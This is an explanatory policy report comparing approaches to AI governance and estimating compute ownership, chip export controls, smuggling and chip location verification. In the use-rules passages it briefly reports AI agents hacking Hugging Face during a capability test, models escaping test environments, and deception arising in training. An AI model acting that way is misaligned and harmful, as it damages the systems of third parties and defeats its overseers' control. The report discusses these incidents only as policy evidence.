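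Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) accept a more limited goal, arguing that the United States can't use export controls to stop the spread of frontier AI but can regulate it better at home. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly acknowledge that rules on frontier companies would still be necessary but might not be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help make biological weapons. They "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risk, but they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is roughly where supporters of resilience would begin.

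### Regulating uses and building defences

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The paper makes an exception for some duties on developers, such as transparency requirements.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee might gather the employee's public posts and then ask a model for a persuasive email. Because the request looks like ordinary marketing, a model could avoid helping such attackers only by also refusing honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at the attack's target, in email filters, browser protections and staff training. For biological weapons, they would have suppliers screen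 orders and control access to dangerous materials.

Many laws on use already exist. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado places discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data under a separate layer of law that covers how people use a system, and wants frontier laws to stay focused on exceptional dangers. Similarly, the House draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI but let them keep regulating its use.

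Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They expect these policies to become more burdensome and less effective. The knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and a government or rich company can afford even an expensive training run. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor ever smaller data centres.

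A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. It puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. To widen that gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to closed ones. The paper warns that this could lead to permanent state control over what researchers may publish. It does not oppose every precaution. It describes chip export controls as a modest measure and accepts that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

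Controls of this kind could also appear to work for years until a leak, a theft or a cheaper training method defeats them, and by then hospitals and power companies may have done little to protect themselves. Limiting AI to a few suppliers is also risky, because everyone who relies on the same model shares its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that chip controls and compulsory safety tests favour whoever already owns the compute.

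If Sastry and colleagues are right that frontier models will keep needing the most compute, the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is more convincing for old capabilities than for new ones. Tracking chip supply may still give a regulator warning of the next advance, but it probably won't keep older capabilities away from criminals.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Experts would use AI to test the security of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Organisations beyond the technology industry would pay outsiders to report flaws. As a precedent, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. Fuzzers have been freely available for years, and defenders adopted them as standard tools.

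The history they cite is less reassuring than it first appears, because they acknowledge that early internet attacks did great damage before defences caught up. They also admit that resilience needs legislators, agencies and private organisations to work together, which the US federal government does badly. This is a serious practical weakness, because a president can restrict a handful of companies fairly quickly, but securing thousands of hospitals takes money and years of work.

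Supporters of open-weight models make a related argument about defence. More than 270 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Some signatories also have money at stake, since open models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

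The best evidence for the defensive argument comes from Hugging Face, which AI agents from OpenAI hacked in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. They then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and contained the attack "very quickly", the company's head of machine learning told CNBC. This shows that a defender may need a model without strict safeguards, though giving verified defenders special access to closed models might have met the same need.

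### Harm that comes before use

The same attack is a problem for the case for use rules alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. The harm therefore came from development work, not from a customer's use of a product. The Cato Institute also refers to recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments while companies were running them internally. A law that applies only once a bank or hospital deploys an AI system would come too late for cases like these.

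Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some of a model's worst properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to arise during training, before it has any outside users. Later users could do little to detect them. Rules on uses are also not necessarily lighter than rules on developers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

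How fast AI advances and spreads also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign so far of rapid adoption in high-stakes tasks, and slow adoption would give regulators time to learn from experience. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and forecasts a profound jump in capabilities beginning within two to ten years. If that is right, regulators may have little real use to learn from before the stakes become very high.

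These objections count more against use rules than against resilience. Secure software protects a company from both criminals and rogue agents, whether or not anyone has released the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves. Hugging Face did contain the attack, but only after the agents had broken in, and an attack with a biological weapon might leave no comparable chance to recover.

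Rules on use also have to be checkable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it is running, and finds that major commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The fifteen are ready to use only when the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state. The ratings also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines, who are a large part of the reason for regulating use.

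### What each approach would count

The approaches lead to different governance coverage figures because they differ on what needs governing. The table shows one reasonable way to calculate each figure. The last row measures how well society protects likely targets, so it isn't strictly governance coverage.

| Approach | Counted as covered | Out of | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | H100e in data centres that inspectors can check | All AI compute, in H100e | What the chips are computing |
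| Developers | AI spending or compute of companies with enforceable duties | AI spending or compute of all frontier developers, including state laboratories | Cheap models and released weights |
| Uses | Deployments whose operators must follow rules that someone can check | All consequential deployments, including private ones | Training and internal deployment |
| Resilience | Hospitals, power grids and suppliers that pass a security test | All organisations of those kinds | The AI systems themselves |

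A hospital might sort patients with a Chinese open-weight model on chips in a registered data centre. The hardware count includes the chips, and the use count includes the deployment if medical rules apply to it. The developer count probably leaves the deployment out because the company that trained the model is abroad. An American developer might use an unreleased model to write its own software. The hardware and developer counts can both include that work, but the use count would normally miss it. Because the counts measure different things, a country with 80% coverage on one and 30% on another can't average them.

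### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for protection against a catastrophe that may never come. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

- How concentrated is AI compute? If a few companies within reach of willing governments hold most of it, hardware and developer rules can both achieve high coverage with little bureaucracy. A large share in small or hostile hands would strengthen the case for resilience.
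- Can anyone check where chips are and what a data centre is doing? Hardware rules depend on this entirely. Developer rules depend on it for finding companies that hide.
- Do legal thresholds catch the systems that matter? Any simple test leaves gaps that someone can exploit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recalls a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then built a system whose missiles came down before completing a full orbit. Developers could treat a limit on FLOP or revenue in the same way.
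- Do model weights stay with their developers? As long as they do, the developer can change or withdraw a model when a regulator demands it. After a release or theft, that power is largely gone, and rules on users and better defences have to do more of the work.
- Can governments count the physical capacity that AI might direct, such as industrial robots? A chip register and a list of frontier developers would both miss most of it. Existing rules on factories may reach the machines, but they were not necessarily written with AI control in mind.
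- Can any authority enforce the rules? It would need skilled staff, access to sites and records, and penalties that a very rich company or a foreign state would notice. Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about the US government's competence apply to chip inspectors and company auditors as much as to the people who would have to secure hospitals.

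## How much AI compute is held by companies that governments can reach

Epoch AI provides the best public evidence on who owns AI compute. It estimates that ownership is highly concentrated, but that the leading developers use a smaller share than readers might expect from their fame.

The shares below are upper limits on governance coverage because they count compute that a government could regulate, whether or not any law applies to it yet.

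### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

The calculation starts with chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports the most confidence in its estimate for Nvidia, which has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chip families. It reports the least confidence in its estimate for Amazon, where known data centres give a reliable minimum but the central figure depends on indirect evidence. Most of the 90% confidence intervals (ranges with an estimated 90% chance of containing the true number) span about a factor of two. The count covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but omits smaller designers. It also includes chips that owners have since retired, which matters little while most of the chips are so new.

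Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners, using company accounts, capital spending and reports of large purchases, but it doesn't apply a strict legal test of ownership. Outside investors own part of some data centres used by xAI (now SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX) and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, but the estimates may still credit the chips to the technology company. A law would need a tighter definition, because a duty on "the owner" could otherwise fall on a company that exists only to finance the building and has no say in how the chips are used.

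Sales figures are less helpful for finding out who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead starts with how much electrical power a company's chips can draw. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this most likely refers to the computing equipment and not the whole building, and uses 1.95 gigawatts after small corrections. It then assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time.

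An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. A newer GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts but does the arithmetic of 2.5 H100s, which works out to about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet contains both, plus some older chips, and averages roughly 890 H100e per megawatt:

1,950 megawatts × 890 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million H100e

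Epoch AI checked this estimate by converting OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion to chips, using rental prices at the time. That gave 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the original estimate.

There is less evidence on the other developers. Anthropic's starting figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, so it may be biased. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon chips at two campuses, on top of chips it rented elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute goes to the lab. SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because most of its compute was in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

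### How much compute exists and who owns it

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but not all of it was running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running, the amount sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference case but doesn't claim to know the true lag. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it was down to weeks. The full lag could be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company has received the chips.

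Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the AI compute sold, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents.

The share appears as "over two-thirds" in the headline of the same analysis and as "over 70%" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Both loosely describe the 71% estimate. "Over 60%" would also be consistent with it, and a share in the 60s could also come from an earlier quarter or from leaving out Oracle, which Epoch AI says people only sometimes count as a hyperscaler. A legal or policy document that uses such a figure should name the companies and the date.

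Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPU chips. Google's total was nearly as much as that of all owners outside the five hyperscalers combined. Meta owned about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the five hyperscalers.

### How much the leading developers use

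In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute that five leading developers had available at the end of 2025 for research, training and running models:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
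| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The share of the world total depends on which total goes underneath:

- 6.1 ÷ 20 million sold = 31%
- 6.1 ÷ 16 million operating = 38%
- 6.1 ÷ 12 million operating = 51%

The first of these figures compares running chips with sold chips, so it understates the developers' share of running chips. The last is probably too high, because if chips took two quarters to come into service, OpenAI would have had fewer of the newest and fastest ones by December, and the estimate of its compute would have to fall along with the total. The most sensible single figure is therefore 38%, which fits Epoch AI's earlier and more tentative conclusion that the five developers probably had less than half.

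The 6.1 million total is approximate because it is a sum of medians. Most of the intervals extend further above the median than below it, so the median for the combined total is probably somewhat higher. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, a rough 90% range for the total would be 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33% to 47% of 16 million. The real range is likely to be wider, because several of the estimates share assumptions about chips and power.

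The size of a developer's compute also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI excludes from OpenAI's total the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI neither pays for it nor necessarily controls it. That capacity may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI does include in Anthropic's total the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, perhaps 10% of the total, because Anthropic pays for them. This accounting is reasonable, but a regulator who copied it would treat two very similar services differently because of the contracts behind them.

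### A rule on owners compared with a rule on developers

Suppose one law applies to the five hyperscalers and another to the five developers. The table uses the 16 million figure and assumes that the hyperscalers' share of running chips is the same as their share of chips sold.

| Law applies to | Compute within reach, H100e | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 11.4 million | 71% |
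| Five developers | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Either group | About 12.0 million | About 75% |
| Neither group | About 4.0 million | About 25% |

The two laws together reach barely more compute than the law on hyperscalers alone. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs mostly use their parents' chips, Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rented from Microsoft and Oracle. SpaceXAI is the clearest addition, at about 4% of the operating stock. The combined share could be a little higher than 75% because OpenAI also rented from CoreWeave, which isn't one of the five hyperscalers, but Epoch AI doesn't say how much of OpenAI's compute came from CoreWeave.

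This makes the owners the better starting point for a government that wants to know about as much compute as possible. But at least half of the hyperscalers' compute was used for something other than these five developers' work. Much of it runs ordinary products. Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements, which use large AI models, took up about half of its AI compute in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. A law that required owners to report in detail on every chip would therefore give officials a lot of information about ordinary products such as advertising.

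Cloud providers could act as independent intermediaries for only about half of the leading developers' compute, the part that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use the other 52% (3.2 million of 6.1 million H100 equivalents), and all three depend mainly on chips owned by their own corporate group.

The remaining 25% of the stock is outside both laws. Chinese owners hold about a fifth of that, and smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, and the owners in Epoch AI's "Other" category hold the rest. These owners may rent chips to smaller AI developers, to people who run open-weight models, or to researchers in biology and robotics. This compute could still enable harm. It amounts to four million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI had, although it is spread among many owners and no one could easily use it all for a single training run.

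A law that regulates AI developers may cover a larger share of the world's compute over time, even if nobody amends it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Based on chips sold, its share rose from about 6% to 9%. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough evidence for a stable trend, and growth at that pace would soon be limited by chip production.

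### Owner, host country and user

A government can usually act against a company based in its territory, a building located there, or someone who does business there. With AI compute, the company, the data center and its customers may be in three different countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many customers work remotely through the cloud.

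Some of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks show how the roles divide:

| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | Main known user | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Colossus 1 | United States | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | About 300,000 |
| Horinger | China | Huawei | Not stated | 81,000 |

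Colossus 1 shows how quickly the last two roles can be split between companies. SpaceXAI built it for its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The chips stayed in Memphis with the same owner, but the company deciding what to run on them changed. A list of owners would not show that change.

The United States hosts as dominant a share of AI compute as it owns. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A purely territorial agreement between the two governments could therefore cover at most about 82%, and only if both cooperated fully.

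The 72% of AI compute in the United States and the 71% that hyperscalers own do not fully overlap, because American hyperscalers fairly often build data centres abroad. The five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, all American, own about 75% of the operating stock, so the United States has legal authority over at least that share, through the owner, the site or both. The share is higher if other companies own some of the chips on US territory.

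Other governments can reach much less compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on European AI policy, puts Europe's current share of world compute at 5%, measured in gigawatts. None of the five hyperscalers is European. European regulators can inspect local sites, but for the other 95% they have to rely on companies wanting to sell in Europe. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading countries in supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers.

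Smaller host countries can still matter a great deal. The fifth-largest known AI data centre by power, at 473 megawatts, is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Chips in a third country could belong to an American company and serve a Chinese customer. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to use cloud compute outside China, subject to sanctions checks and limits on what they do with it. The host government has the most direct power over the building, but it may know less than the other parties about the work done there.

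Public data on individual sites is incomplete, and the OECD's count of cloud regions doesn't measure compute. Epoch AI's data-centre hub is the closest thing to a map, and now lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Most of these sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the hub covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The location of about half of the world's AI compute is therefore probably not public, although researchers have a fairly good idea which companies own most of it.

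Even when a site is listed, its user may be unknown because contracts between AI companies and cloud providers are often secret, though a government could demand to see them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China is using compute without a know-your-customer rule or something similar. A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to find out who is renting their chips.

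### Chinese compute and Huawei's output

Both 5% and 10% are defensible estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute. The lower figure covers what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about 1 million H100e. It omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100e, or about a third of China's total compute. That would put China's total at roughly 2 million H100e, about 10% of the world's stock, which matches the figure from the import data. Neither figure counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

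Official statistics offer little help. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts AI supercomputers using Epoch AI's data, but for China it counts only verified systems and treats the result as a lower bound. It leaves China out of its chart of planned projects because too little information is available.

Comparisons between countries also depend on whether capacity is measured in electricity or computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia hosts 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. Stargate Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt. Horinger has about a fifth of Abilene's power capacity but less than a twelfth of its computing power. If most Chinese sites resemble Horinger, a comparison in gigawatts makes China look considerably stronger than one in H100e. An international agreement that capped data centres by power would allow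 less computing power to whichever country had the less efficient chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100 equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Within the confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power reaches at most 6% of Nvidia's. These figures compare performance on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

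An extra 880,000 H100e would still be a large addition to China's stock of about 2 million. If China gained nothing else in 2026 and the world total tripled to 60 million, China would have about 2.9 million H100e and its share would fall to about 5%. Imports and smuggling will presumably push the real figure higher. As of Epoch AI's April ownership estimates, Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 chip to China.

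Who makes the chips affects who can attach conditions to them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI computing power, at least by rated speed. The United States can require Nvidia to put tracking features in the chips it exports, but it can't require this of Huawei. Coverage of Huawei's chips would depend on the Chinese government's rules and on whether it let outsiders check that they were followed.

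### What growth does to a fixed list

All of these estimates describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since then. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 (using a slightly different conversion), more than all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

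If a regulator had listed every hyperscaler site at the end of 2025 and made rules for the chips there, the rules would have covered 14.2 million of a total stock of 20 million H100e, or 71%. If the total stock tripled in the following year, as it did in 2025, and the listed sites stayed the same size, coverage would fall to 24%. A second tripling would reduce it to 8%.

Sites also grow. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and now has 818,000, an increase of 74%. If every site on the list grew by that much while the world total tripled, coverage would fall to 41%, compared with 24% if the sites didn't grow. Even then, the regulator would lose track of most of the world's AI compute within a year, without any company breaking a rule.

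More generally, if the stock grows by a factor g in a year:

new coverage = (old coverage + (g − 1) × share of added compute covered) ÷ g

If compute triples in a year (g = 3), the year's additions are twice the existing stock. A regulator who covers 90% of existing chips but only 30% of new ones ends the year covering 50% of the total, while one who covers 30% of existing chips and 90% of new ones ends at 70%. When money and staff are short, it makes sense to cover new chips first.

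Growth may be slowing a little. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. If that rate lasted, the total stock would eventually grow at about the same pace. A fixed list that initially covered 71% of the stock would then cover 28% after one year and 11% after two, so the slowdown would give the regulator very little extra time.

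A law that lists companies stays up to date longer than one that lists sites because it also covers whatever those companies build next. The five hyperscalers' share rose during 2024 and 2025, so a law that named them at the start of 2024 would have gained coverage. But new kinds of owner are appearing. SpaceX began renting out its data centres in 2026, and its customers include Anthropic and Google. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in the same year, which would move chips from the hyperscalers' share to its own. A law that applied to anyone holding more than a set amount of AI compute would cover both companies, provided that they had to report when they passed that threshold.

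## Whether AI chips can be tracked after they are sold

Rules for anyone who holds a large stock of AI chips work only if officials can find the holders, and chips can change owners and countries after the first sale. American export controls are the most developed rules on where AI chips may go, and they offer the best evidence on whether a government can track a chip after it is sold. Their aim is narrower than governing AI capacity in general, since the United States uses them to keep advanced chips from China and certain other countries.

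### What counts as a controlled chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, using a test based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It revised the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, replaced data exchange speed. The 2023 rule controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a lower TPP but a high performance density.

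Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design products just below it. Nvidia developed the H20 for China to comply with the controls, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth (about 220,000 H100e) before the United States required a licence for it in April 2025.

Many of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over them because their production depends on American technology. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a controlled chip remains subject to American rules after a foreign company builds it into a server.

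A seller needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled chip to a restricted country, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. BIS may refuse applications by default or judge each one on its merits. It can also attach conditions that apply after delivery, such as requiring the buyer to check who uses the chips.

### How the rules have changed

The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, partly because chips were reaching China through other places. Those controls remain the basis of the system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), it would have given close American partners almost free access, given countries under arms embargoes none, and put dozens of others under national caps. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*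 (2025) puts each cap at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it told its officials to ignore the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Under a more selective replacement, sellers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on each transaction, including the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP) and destination. These reports would give BIS part of a chip register, but they don't record where chips go after reaching that destination.

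Policy on direct sales to China has moved back and forth. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

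Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 sales to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s, they would have supplied almost 880,000 H100e. That is about as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026, and more than the central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025. How much compute China gets can therefore depend as much on licensing policy as on enforcement.

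### How many chips reached China

The earlier figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates the number in two ways.

The first starts with public allegations in indictments and investigative journalism, which cover about 282,000 H100e in total. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, a gap of 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed says it follows export law.

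Epoch AI discounts these allegations for error and then scales them up for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half of the alleged Megaspeed chips reached China, the total including the smaller cases is about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central assumptions are a further 20% discount for inaccurate reporting and a detection rate of 25%, which together raise the estimate to about 610,000. Its full simulation has a median of 530,000. The detection rate is largely a guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, and the total implied by the same cases is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

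The second approach starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might handle in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through these sellers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the first because it is based on specific cases.

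The shares below use 20 million H100e as the world total and about 1.2 million as the amount China had bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's comparisons imply the 1.2 million figure.

| Estimate | Smuggled compute, H100e | Share of world compute | Share of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5% | About 20% |
| Median | 660,000 | 3% | About 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 8% | About 57% |

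Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) later said press reports pointed to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e in total through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI takes some of its market assumptions from CNAS.

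Customs data give a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, with the same mix and prices as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can disagree for other reasons. Some of these servers may also appear in the allegations, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

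In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. By October 2026 the company was instead calling the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, according to the news site Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Together, the smuggling allegations amount to about a quarter of China's legal and domestic compute, which is hard to call insignificant. The amount might seem insignificant if one counts only the strongest evidence. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of the Supermicro servers reached China within two months. That would be around 29,000 H100e, and the smaller cases would bring the total to about 60,000, or 5% of China's legal and domestic compute. But this total leaves out the whole Megaspeed case, most of the Supermicro case and all undetected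 smuggling. Even Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only 3% of the world total, so smuggling has weakened the policy towards China much more than it has reduced governance coverage as a whole.

Location checks on Nvidia chips would also miss chips diverted at the factory stage. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* refers to allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC despite the controls. The November 2026 rule addresses this kind of risk by setting stricter requirements for what factories and packaging companies must establish about a chip's designer.

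### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the version that relies on delays, which works roughly like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh question.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware. The server can check the signature and so identify the chip.
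3. The server measures how long the reply took.
4. The delay sets a maximum distance, which is the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay between a server and a chip allows a distance of up to 150 km between them. If a chip in a data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km of that server. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer. Officials can therefore rule out China without learning exactly which building the chip is in.

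A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. Network congestion can delay a reply even from a nearby chip, so a 20-millisecond delay could come from a chip in either Malaysia or China. The servers therefore have to be near the data centres they check. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is 0.5% of the value of the chips in the Supermicro indictment. IAPS also thought the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million to introduce.

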